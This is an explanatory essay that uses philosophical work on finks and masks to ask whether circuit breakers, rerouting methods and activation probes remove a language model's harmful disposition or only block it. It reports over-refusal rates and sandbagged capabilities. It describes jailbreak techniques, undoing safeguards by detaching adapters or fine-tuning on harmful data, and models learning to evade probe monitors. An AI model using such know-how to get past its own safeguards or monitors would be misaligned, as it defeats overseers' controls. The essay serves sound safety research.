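# Intrinsic finks in AI models: do circuit breakers and internal shutoffs remove a harmful disposition or only block it?

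## The question and the terms it needs

In philosophy, a disposition is a thing's tendency to respond in a certain way to some condition. The condition is called the stimulus, and the response is called the manifestation. Fragility is the usual example. A fragile glass tends to break when struck, and it is fragile even while it sits untouched on a shelf. A fink removes a disposition when the stimulus arrives, before the manifestation can occur. An intrinsic fink is part of the thing said to have the disposition, and philosophers disagree about whether intrinsic finks are possible.

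The idea bears on AI safety because developers build some safeguards into language models. Circuit breakers, for instance, interrupt an answer when the internal patterns behind harmful output appear. If a model with such a safeguard never gives a harmful answer, it may have lost the disposition to give one, or it may still have the disposition while something inside it blocks it. Someone who read only the answers could not tell which, but in the second case harmful answers could return as soon as somebody disabled the part that blocks them.

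*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that after further training on data that was up to three-quarters harmful, Qwen3.5-9B answered no differently from a copy trained only on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. According to the paper, the most likely explanations are that the harmful training had mainly changed the answers the model gives without reasoning, and that reasoning let its earlier safety training take effect again. A model that passes a safety test with reasoning on may therefore fail the same test with reasoning off. Whether such a model has a harmful disposition even when reasoning is on depends on what counts as having a disposition.

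### The simple conditional analysis

For much of the twentieth century the standard answer was a single "if" sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed it. In its general form, the simple conditional analysis runs:

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s.

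If this were right, the question about safeguarded models would hardly arise, because a model that would not give a harmful answer when asked would not be disposed to give one, whatever went on inside it.

The philosopher C. B. Martin refuted the analysis with an imaginary machine called an electro-fink, in an argument that circulated by word of mouth for years before he published it in 1994. Suppose a wire is live if and only if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink is attached to a dead wire, and when it senses an approaching conductor, it immediately makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the conditional is true, but the wire is dead as long as no conductor is near. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. In that case, the untouched wire has the disposition,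 but the conditional is false. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, concludes that the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

The reverse cycle resembles a safeguard. The forward cycle also matters because it shows how a test can go wrong. A tester who trains a model further until it gives a harmful answer may have given the model the disposition that the test was supposed to detect.

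A disposition can disappear after its stimulus arrives and still be gone in time to prevent the response, because many dispositions take time to act. David Lewis makes this point in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) to answer the objection that the disposition must either outlast the arrival of the stimulus, in which case the response should follow, or vanish in the same instant, which is not how causes normally operate. Charge accumulates, or tiny cracks spread, and if the disposition goes away partway through, the process stops before it is complete. Lewis therefore changes Martin's example so that the response is a flow of current strong and long enough to electrocute someone, rather than any flow at all. The machine then only needs to be quick, and is just a sensitive, fast-acting circuit breaker. A language model also produces its answer piece by piece, so something can cut off a harmful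 answer partway through. Lewis's qualification applies here too. In such a case the disposition to complete the process is finkish, but the disposition to begin it is not.

A second objection is that the wire or glass really has a compound disposition, one part of which is a disposition to lose the other, and that it is misleading to mention only one part. Lewis doubted this, but he also gave a case that the objection does not apply to. A sorcerer who likes a fragile glass does nothing to it but watch, resolved that if anyone strikes it he will instantly cast a spell that makes it no longer fragile. The glass would not break if struck. But it is a perfect duplicate of the other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile, and Lewis holds that perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. So the glass is fragile, and the simple analysis is false.

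This argument relies on the idea that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning they depend on what a thing is like in itself and not on its surroundings. The glass's material is intrinsic to it, while having a sorcerer for a protector is extrinsic. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, who defend the simple analysis, reject this idea. On their view, a live wire attached to the reverse-cycle machine is disposed to conduct when touched in the absence of the machine, but not disposed to conduct when touched. These are different dispositions, and the simple analysis gets both right. However, their view implies that two wires alike in every internal respect can differ in whether they are live. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* raises another objection to Choi: defining "fragile" requires listing everything that could interfere, and it is hard to see how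 to complete the list except by writing "and anything else that stops a fragile thing from breaking", which is circular.

### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis kept a conditional but gave it a different job. He assumed that every disposition has a causal basis, an underlying property that would join with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. For a glass this is something like its molecular structure. A finkishly fragile glass has such a property, call it B, and would lose B if anyone struck it. It is nevertheless true that if someone struck it and it kept B, it would break. That supposition is more far-fetched than the bare supposition of a blow, but it still makes sense, and the reformed analysis rests on it:

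x is disposed at time t to respond to s with r if and only if there are an intrinsic property B, which x has at t, and a later time t′, such that, were x to undergo s at t and keep B until t′, s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's responding with r.

Lewis called this an "unlovely mouthful", but each clause is there to block a particular mistake.

The basis of a disposition has to be intrinsic, or dispositions would be assigned to the wrong things. Suppose Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but has a very large brother who is neither, and anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt. The disposition responsible for that belongs to the brother. If extrinsic properties could serve as bases, it would belong to Willie, because having such a brother is an extrinsic property of his.

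The supposition that x keeps B until t′ handles finks, where t′ is late enough for B to produce the response. This test correctly classifies the sorcerer's glass as fragile and the wire on the reverse cycle as live.

B and the stimulus must also *cause* the response. Without that requirement, almost any property could serve as B. For example, a glass might not be fragile now but become fragile when first struck. If struck, it would keep its colour and break, so its colour would count as a basis for fragility.

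Lewis uses the phrase "x-complete" to handle a subtler case, which Martin pointed out. Suppose a glass breaks when struck only if it has two properties, B and B′, and this glass has only B, but the blow itself would give it B′. The glass would break, and B would be among the causes, but before the blow the glass lacks B′, which fragility also requires. Lewis therefore asks for a cause that is complete with respect to x's own intrinsic properties, even if outside events also contribute. A model is like this glass if it has most of what it needs to give a harmful answer and would get the rest only from a tester's extra training.

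When we ask what a thing would do if the stimulus arrived, we must hold fixed only the basis of its disposition, which requires some idea of what that basis is. Lewis rejects the seemingly simpler option of holding its whole intrinsic character fixed. A glass has to bend or vibrate to break, so it could not break if its intrinsic character stayed the same under a blow. A language model's internal state likewise has to change for it to answer anything.

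### Finks and masks

A fink is one of the things that can stop a disposition from manifesting when its stimulus occurs. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird (2008) illustrate how finks differ from the others with a household fire that is disposed to burn the building down if it gets too hot. The owners install a heat detector that sets off sprinklers. If the fire gets that hot, the sprinklers douse it. They are a fink because they remove the fire's disposition before it can do the damage.

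Suppose instead that the detector drops fireproof steel plates into place around the fireplace. The fire burns as fiercely as before and is just as dangerous, but it cannot spread. The plates are a mask, which Bird calls an "antidote". From the street the two houses look the same, but they respond differently to interference. If someone lifts the plates while the fire is burning, the house is in danger. If someone shuts off the sprinklers after they have put the fire out, nothing happens until somebody lights another.

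Finking and masking both differ from removal, which is the loss of a disposition's causal basis. A finked disposition keeps its basis until the stimulus occurs, and a masked one keeps it throughout. In a language model, removal would mean that the harmful response could not return without new learning.

Some cases are both fink and mask. Handfield and Bird describe firefighters who spray a building after a fire starts in the lobby. The water soaks the building, so it is no longer disposed to burn down, and also interferes with the fire already burning. Handfield and Bird see no objection to calling the case both, depending on the details.

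Masks also raise a problem for Lewis's reformed analysis that finks do not. A fragile glass inside packing material keeps its molecular structure when struck but does not break, so the analysis seems to imply that it is not fragile. Lewis would describe the stimulus more fully. A poison, for example, is disposed to kill if someone ingests it *without its antidote*. He suspected that the remaining disagreement was one of "book-keeping". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply is in tension with his case against the simple analysis. If the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, while an unpacked duplicate is, then dispositions are not intrinsic. The reformed analysis therefore does not settle much about masks until one decides what counts as part of the stimulus.

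### The parts of a language model

To apply any of this to a language model, we need to know what inside the model could serve as a causal basis. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a model as a mathematical function. The function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary. Other software uses the scores to pick the next token, adds it to the list and runs the function again.

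The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that fix this function. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same while the model answers. A large change in what a model does can come from a small change in its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cites a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

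Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes while processing one input. The model computes them in a series of layers, each working on what the previous layer produced. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) writes the result at layer *l* for the token in position *i* as a vector, a list of *D* numbers. A pattern of activations that carries some content, such as the harmfulness of a request, is a representation of that content. Researchers can sometimes identify the layer where a representation forms. In one model, *How Alignment Routes* (2026) located the detection of politically sensitive content at layers 15 and 16, and a component that responds to that detection at layer 17.

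Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned language. It adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the model's error on new examples. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) stresses that every objective shares one set of weights, so safety training acts on the same numbers as all other training. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer instead freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a set of small added matrices that *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (2026) likens to a pair of spectacles. As long as the adapter remains separate, anyone who can remove it gets the original model back.

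Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between answers, and developers use those choices to train a second model to score answers. They then use the scores to guide the fine-tuning.

### Being capable and being disposed

Handfield and Bird remark that a person may be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke. But someone disposed to do something can presumably do it, so saying that a person is disposed to do something is a stronger claim than saying that they are capable of it.

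Research on AI has a similar pair of terms. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, which are systematic tendencies in its behaviour, and attribute risk to the combination of the two. They suggest that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion.

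Researchers disagree about when a model counts as having a capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out one conception on which a model can add if any circuit inside it can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. This is close to requiring a causal basis. Harding and Sharadin prefer a conditional account, on which a model can do something if, under some suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it tried. By "trying" they mean only that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task. They argue that RLHF changes how often a model tries to do something but leaves most of its capabilities intact. Their reasons are that RLHF changes the weights little compared with earlier training, that further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and that the right prompts get around it.

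If that is correct, evidence that a safeguarded model *can* still write a harmful answer is not enough to show that it is disposed to write one. The model might be like the person who could smoke but has no inclination to. Evidence for a fink or a mask must show a tendency that something is holding back.

We also have to specify which object has the disposition, which philosophers call its bearer. Harding and Sharadin take the model to be the core function alone and count everything around it as background. If an external filter caught every harmful output, then, the model would keep its ability, masked, while the system made up of model and filter would lack it. They also imagine RLHF that worked so perfectly that no prompt could get the model to try to produce harmful output. They are inclined to say that this training has removed the ability, but they admit that this is awkward for their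 account, because it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Users would see no harmful answers in either case, but the filter is outside the model, while the training changes the model's weights.

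## How circuit breakers interrupt a harmful answer

A circuit breaker, unlike an output filter, is a safeguard trained into the model's own computation. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* as an alternative to refusal training. They argued that a model trained to refuse can still enter the internal states that produce harmful output. If an attacker gets past the refusal, for example with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak), the model can answer as well as it ever could. Adversarial training, which uses examples of known attacks, helps against those attacks but often fails against new ones.

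Zou and colleagues therefore targeted the harmful output rather than the prompts that lead to it. Countless prompts might get a model to write instructions for a weapon, but the researchers argued that the representations the model uses while writing them do not depend on the prompt. A safeguard tied to those representations should work against attacks nobody has thought of yet. They also pointed out that an attacker has to keep control through every step of an answer, so the defender has many chances to interrupt it.

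### Representation rerouting, step by step

The main circuit-breaker method, representation rerouting, starts with two copies of one model. Training changes only an adapter attached to one copy. The other copy stays frozen for comparison, to show where each representation pointed before training.

The developer also needs a circuit breaker set, which contains harmful text, and a retain set, which contains text the model should keep handling as before. To build the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues prompted an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests and answers, then removed any that closely resembled the benchmark they planned to test on. Their retain set combined ordinary instructional conversations with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

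At each training step, both copies process a batch from each set, and the method compares their activations at chosen layers. In the experiments on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open-weight models, these were layers 10 and 20. The comparison yields two losses, a loss being a number that training tries to make smaller. For harmful text the loss is

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h′)),

where h is the frozen copy's representation of the text and h′ is the adapted copy's. The cosine measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, whatever their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

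Suppose a representation has only two numbers and h is (3, 4). Before training, h′ is also (3, 4), so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training moves h′ to (4, −3), the two vectors are at right angles and the loss is 0. Moving h′ to (−3, −4) would make the cosine −1, but ReLU turns that into 0, so going past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. Doubling h′ from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would leave the loss at 1 because the direction would be the same. The idea is that a vector at right angles to the old one has no component along the old direction, which should make it as useless as possible for the model's further processing of harmful content.

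For text in the retain set, the loss is the ordinary straight-line (L2) distance between the two copies' representations:

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖₂.

This penalises any change, whether in direction or in length. Without it, the adapter could satisfy the rerouting loss by scrambling everything.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change during training. At step t of T,

rerouting weight = α(1 − t/2T) and retain weight = α · t/2T,

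where α is a constant that the developer picks. At t = 0 the rerouting weight is α and the retain weight is 0. At t = T both are α/2. For Llama-3-8B, with α = 10 and T = 150, the weights start at 10 and 0, pass through 7.5 and 2.5 at the halfway point, and finish at 5 and 5. So training first pushes the harmful representations away hard, while almost nothing protects the others, and then puts more and more effort into keeping harmless behaviour where it was. Equal weights at the end do not mean equal influence, because the rerouting loss can never exceed 1 and a distance has no upper limit. The whole procedure took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

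Neither loss specifies what the model should output in place of a harmful answer, and a circuit-broken model under attack tends to produce gibberish. Zou and colleagues mentioned steering the representations towards a refusal, or towards the signal that ends an answer, but left this to future work. They did try steering harmful representations towards random directions, an approach they adopted from an earlier method for making models unlearn dangerous knowledge. On Llama-3-8B, one version of this failed to train, and another let through 9.7% of attacks, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, random directions stopped slightly more attacks than the cosine loss but reduced general ability somewhat.

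When a model that already refuses harmful requests receives one, its activations are mostly those that precede a refusal. Rerouting them would damage the refusal and leave the harmful process unchanged. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from the training data and kept the harmful replies. The model then processes text that looks like a harmful answer already under way, as it would if an attacker had got past the refusal, and this brings out the representations that the method has to reroute. They also added examples of proper refusals to the retain set to preserve the existing refusals.

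On Llama-3-8B, including replies without requests reduced average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set reduced it further, to 0.6%, but made the model worse at ordinary conversation.

### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues measured attack success on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They tested the plain requests without any attack, then with nine kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with in some of these ten conditions, and the average across all ten.

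| Test | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Another model rewords the request repeatedly | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Attacker optimises the input's numerical form | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

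The third row shows the most about how the method works. In this test, the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer, so a model that relies on refusing at the start can no longer do so. The original Llama-3-8B complied 84.9% of the time, while the rerouted model almost never did. A version of Mistral-7B adversarially trained against one particular attack did slightly better than the rerouted model on that attack, but it complied 31.7% of the time on average across all ten tests.

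General ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of ten, Mistral-7B went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3-8B from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral-7B and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3-8B. But the rerouted models refused more harmless requests. On 500 real user requests, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B. Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

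Zou and colleagues also tried the method on an agent, a model that acts by calling software functions, for example to send an email. They wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, including fraud and harassment. The original Llama-3-8B carried out 58% of them, and 82% when the tester forced it to begin its response with a function call. After rerouting, the model carried out 8% and 14% respectively, and its score on a benchmark of ordinary function calls rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. In a model that takes images as well as text, rerouting cut compliance from 91.0% to 14.3% when the attacker had altered the image to provoke a harmful answer.

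These results are from 2024 and come from tests on small models in single exchanges. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that later, stronger attacks succeeded more often.

Protection also depended on which kinds of harm the training data covered. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3-8B on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted requests in its own category well, but its resistance to the others depended largely on how similar they were to that category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Mistral-7B's results depended less on the training category. So the method may not need examples of every attack, but it does need examples of roughly every kind of harm. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained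 LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) makes the more general criticism that the results of circuit breaking depend largely on datasets prepared in advance.

### When the interruption happens

Zou and colleagues gave the original and the rerouted Llama-3-8B the same opening words of a harmful answer and compared their representations layer by layer. At layer 5 the representations still matched. From layer 10 on, the cosine similarity between them dropped sharply while the models were still processing the supplied words, before either had generated any. In this example, then, the supplied words alone were enough to trigger the circuit breaker. The change was expected to start at layer 10, because that was the earlier of the two layers the training targeted. The rerouted model's representation vectors also often became much longer, although the training did not require this.

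The interruption sometimes comes later. When the testers put hyphens between the letters of an illegal drug's name, the representations in the rerouted Mistral-7B diverged only after the model had begun to answer. Zou and colleagues describe this as common under attack: the model starts on the harmful content, then lapses into meaningless text before revealing anything useful. Lewis's distinction between beginning a process and completing it fits this case, because the rerouted model still had a tendency to begin a harmful answer to the disguised request, even if it had none to finish one. These observations come from a handful of prompts, so they do not show how often each pattern occurs.

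The distinction also affects how testers count successes. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, attacked a circuit-broken Llama-3-8B through its numerical input and had two automated judges score the answers. One judge counted 90% of the attacks as successful and the other 29%. Simko and colleagues think the first judge tends to judge an answer by its opening words and so marks it as harmful even if the rest is incoherent.

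### The claim to remove hazards

Zou and colleagues sort safeguards by what each one reduces. In their account, input filters reduce a model's exposure to attacks, adversarial training removes particular vulnerabilities, and circuit breakers remove "intrinsic model hazards", meaning the model's ability to produce harmful outputs. They write that removing this ability makes the model intrinsically safer.

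Taken literally, this is a strong claim. A model that has lost the ability to produce a harmful answer presumably has no disposition to produce one, so there would be no disposition for a fink to remove or a mask to hide.

Elsewhere the same paper gives a weaker description, in which circuit breakers interrupt a model while it is responding with harmful output and impede its passage through a series of harmful states. A safeguard could do both and still leave the causal basis of the harmful answer in place. A low attack success rate would be expected under either description, so the attack results do not help to choose between them.

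The method's construction gives some reason to doubt that circuit breakers remove a harmful disposition. The safeguard is an adapter, so detaching it restores the original model. A developer can merge the adapter into the weights before release, which makes it harder to detach but does not change what the model computes. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes the hidden ability of one circuit-broken test model as blocked by active rerouting, not erased. Since the weights stay fixed while a model answers, anything that disappears when a harmful request arrives must be a pattern of activations.

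### Later versions of rerouting

Most later work on rerouting also moves harmful representations while holding others in place, but uses different losses. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed RepBend, whose loss has four terms. The first keeps the representations of safe text close to where they were. The second pushes those of unsafe text away, measuring straight-line distance instead of angle. The third rewards the model for giving similar representations to all unsafe requests, so that it gives one refusal-like response instead of varied gibberish. The fourth keeps the model's word-by-word predictions on safe text close to the original ones. They reported up to 95% fewer successful attacks, with little loss of ability.

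Other groups have found that RepBend can damage a model's useful abilities. The cosine loss has a natural stopping point at a right angle, but RepBend's loss is based on distance, which has no limit. Simko and colleagues observe that the training can diverge unless the developer stops it carefully. In their tests, the released RepBend version of Llama-3-8B scored 49% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the original and circuit-broken versions both scored 75%.

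The circuit-breaking loss compares each new representation only with the old representation of the same text, so nothing in it keeps new harmful representations apart from new harmless ones or brings the harmful ones together. Simko and colleagues replaced it with a triplet loss, a standard tool in image recognition, which requires a representation to be closer to one reference point than to another by at least a set margin. For harmful text, the new representation must be closer to the average of the new harmful representations than to its own old position. For harmless text, it must be closer to its old position than to that harmful average. They proved that the circuit-breaking and RepBend losses are both simplified special cases of their loss.

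Under one strong prompt-based attack, the original Llama-3-8B complied with 52.5% of requests, the circuit-broken version with 13.75%, the RepBend version with 11.25% and the triplet version with none. The triplet version's mathematics score stayed at 74%. The triplet method's results on Mistral-7B were weaker, but still better than those of circuit breaking.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) departed further from the original design in *HARC*. They found that some jailbreaks work by making a request register as harmless inside the model. The activations often register harm later, while the model is writing the harmful answer, but too late to change the outcome. Their method trains the model so that its internal signals for harm and refusal rise together, both at the end of the request and during the first 32 tokens of the answer. A model that has started a harmful answer should then switch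 to a refusal, whereas circuit breaking would make its output break down.

Chua and colleagues also trained circuit breakers for comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B, these lowered average attack success from 43.0% to 12.0%, with almost no change in ability or in refusals of harmless requests. On Qwen-2.5-7B, they lowered it only from 63.2% to 50.9%. HARC lowered it to 9.2% on Llama and 13.3% on Qwen. With RepBend, Qwen-2.5-7B resisted nearly all the attacks, but it also refused every harmless request in both tests of over-refusal.

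Jailbreaks that disguise a request as computer code still succeeded against HARC about 30% of the time, because the model's activations showed little sign of harm for the training to build on. Someone with access to the weights could also undo the safeguard by training the model further on roughly 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues suggest that the change is easy to reverse because it is narrow, which is also why it spares the model's other abilities.

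Wertheizer and colleagues give the least favourable recent assessment of circuit breakers. They tested attacks developed on one model and then used on another. Circuit breakers trained with the original recipe stopped all such attacks on Llama-3-8B and all but 1% on Mistral-7B. But the rerouted Llama-3-8B gave garbled answers to 77.1% of a set of harmless requests, and Mistral-7B to 22.1%. Counting refusals would not have revealed this damage. Llama-3-8B even seemed to improve on that measure, since its refusals on the same requests fell by 48.6 percentage points. Standard ability tests also showed little of the damage, with scores only slightly below the original model's.

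This is hard to reconcile with the 6.2% that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B, particularly as they counted garbled answers as well as refusals. The choice of requests probably explains much of the difference. Zou and colleagues used ordinary conversations, while Wertheizer and colleagues used a benchmark of harmless requests selected because models tend to refuse them. If that explanation is right, the circuit breaker responds to resemblance to harmful content, so it mostly leaves everyday use alone but wrongly interrupts many harmless requests that look harmful. Differences between training runs may also contribute.

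AnchorRep, the method that Wertheizer and colleagues propose instead, pushes a model's representations of harmful requests away from those of a different model, with additional loss terms to protect harmless behaviour. It kept the success rate of transferred attacks at or below 1.1% on five models and garbled no harmless answers. When it fails, the defended model often writes a fluent reply that seems to comply but contains nothing usable, such as a description of a device that does not exist. Wertheizer and colleagues call this hollow compliance and interpret it as the model selectively losing its ability to give real harmful content. This is another claim of removal based mostly on evidence about outputs.

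### Probes that halt the answer

Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler design that leaves the model's representations unchanged. It uses probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They trained the probes on the same two sets of text as before to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, then ran them on every token of an answer. If a probe flagged any token, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a refusal.

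They tried a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, and a small neural network with two hidden layers. For a fair comparison, they set the thresholds so that the probes rejected about as many harmless requests as the rerouted models did. Across five kinds of test, average attack success on Mistral-7B was 80.6% with refusal training alone, 19.0% with the linear probe, 14.3% with the neural network and 11.2% with rerouting. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 32.6%, 9.0%, 6.8% and 3.1%.

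The probes had an easier test than it appears from these numbers, because the attackers did not know about them and did not try to fool them. Zou and colleagues attribute the probes' success to continuous monitoring, which would require an attacker to keep the activations looking harmless throughout the answer, not only at the start.

For the question of finks, the main difference between the designs is where the safeguard is. Rerouting changes the function that computes the model's output, whereas a halting probe leaves that function unchanged and separate software acts on the probe's result. If the model is only the core function, as Harding and Sharadin propose, the probe is outside it, much like an output filter, even though the probe takes its input from inside the function. If the disposition belongs to the whole system, the probe is part of what has the disposition.

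Companies have since put probes to practical use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini, Google's main language model. The study covers only what users send, so these probes detect the stimulus and not a harmful answer in progress. They need little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, where a few harmful words can get lost in the average. A new design that relies on the highest-scoring tokens handled long inputs better. None of the methods tested did much against attackers who adapt to the probe.

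*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that is closer to the original halting probe. A linear probe uses activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers to monitor every exchange as the model answers. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token cannot stop an answer. Its training gives more weight to the tokens it scores as most likely to be harmful, so it can treat the harmless beginning of an answer as harmless even if the answer later becomes harmful.

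If this probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to extract answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, but no single technique that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is much stronger evidence than Zou and colleagues had for their probes, since people were actively trying to beat the system. But the testers faced the probe and the language model together, and the test covered only one narrow area of harm.

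It is still unclear how much a probe detects beyond suspicious wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a harmfulness probe trained on one model keeps about the same accuracy on models derived from it, even though the relevant direction in their activations has rotated by up to 35 degrees. On an independent set of prompts, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work well on another. The garbled answers in Wertheizer and colleagues' study suggest a similar weakness in rerouting.

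*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) combines the two designs by using probes for harmfulness and dishonesty to train the model. One version has sixteen probes at a layer and flags a token if any of them fires. The title refers to the risk that a model trained to satisfy a probe might learn to produce activations the probe misses while still producing harmful content, which would make the probe useless as a monitor.

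## How learned refusal is triggered inside a model

Ordinary refusal training also leaves a mechanism inside the model, even if the developer adds no circuit breaker or probe. Researchers who have traced it describe a causal chain: the model detects what a request is about, a few components respond by passing on a signal, later components strengthen that signal, and the answer opens with a refusal.

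Anthropic's interpretability researchers (Transformer Circuits Thread) traced one example using a prompt that made the model assemble the word "bomb" from its letters. They looked at features, which are patterns of activations that researchers can match with a meaning. The word activated a cluster of features for bombs and weapons, which activated others for harmful requests and refusals. These made "I" more likely as the first word of the answer, as in "I can't help with that".

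### Detection does not settle the answer

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that models can detect sensitive content about equally well and still answer differently, so detection alone isn't enough to produce a refusal. Frank asked four models questions in Chinese about subjects the Chinese government censors, such as Tiananmen. Human reviewers labelled 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 78% of DeepSeek-R1's as propaganda. GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88% of the time, and Phi-4-mini was evasive 59% of the time. Yet in all four models, a linear probe could tell politically sensitive prompts from matched harmless ones with 93.8% to 99.0% accuracy.

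For the figures above, Frank trained the probe on five censored topics and then tested it on prompts about a sixth. A probe can do well on that test only if the model represents something the topics have in common. High accuracy on the training data means little, because Frank had 48 prompts, each represented by thousands of activations, and a probe could separate any two groups of them. It reached 100% on that data even when Frank assigned the labels at random.

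Even so, each held-out topic had only two to eight prompts, and Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. Accuracy fell to 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini when averaged over a fixed band of middle layers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also warn in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious input generalise poorly. There is good evidence that all four models detect political sensitivity to some extent, but weaker evidence that they detect it equally well.

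Frank uses "routing" to mean the step between detection and the kind of answer the model gives, and refusal is only one possible result. Across three generations of one model family, refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero while the answers became more slanted, so a test that counted only refusals would have suggested that the censorship had gone.

### The gate and the heads that depend on it

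Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each token's activations separately. Both add their output to a running total, from which the model computes its next token. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank looked for the components that turn detection into refusal, starting with the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B. The main tests used 120 pairs, each containing a sensitive prompt and a matched control.

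One way to search for the trigger is to measure how strongly each head's output favours refusal words over an ordinary answer. This mostly finds heads in the last layers. It misses the head that Frank eventually identified as the likely trigger, head 17 in layer 17, which ranked only 292nd. A head can trigger refusal even if its own output does little to favour refusal words.

Frank therefore ran a swap test on ten heads that had done well in earlier screening. For each pair, let *s* be the sensitive prompt and *c* the control. The model first writes a short, ordinary answer to *c*. The test then measures how improbable the model finds that answer after each prompt, using the average negative log-probability per token, ℓ. The answer is usually less probable after *s*, so ℓ(*s*) is larger than ℓ(*c*). Swapping one head's activations between the two prompts gives two measures:

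necessity = [ℓ(*s*) − ℓ(*s* with the head's activations from *c*)] / [ℓ(*s*) − ℓ(*c*)]

sufficiency = [ℓ(*c* with the head's activations from *s*) − ℓ(*c*)] / [ℓ(*s*) − ℓ(*c*)]

Frank averaged each fraction's numerator and denominator over all the pairs before dividing. A head that accounted for the whole difference between the prompts would score 100%. Head 17 scored 1.13% for necessity and 0.34% for sufficiency. These effects are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the measurements 10,000 times, and the combined score was never as high as head 17's actual score.

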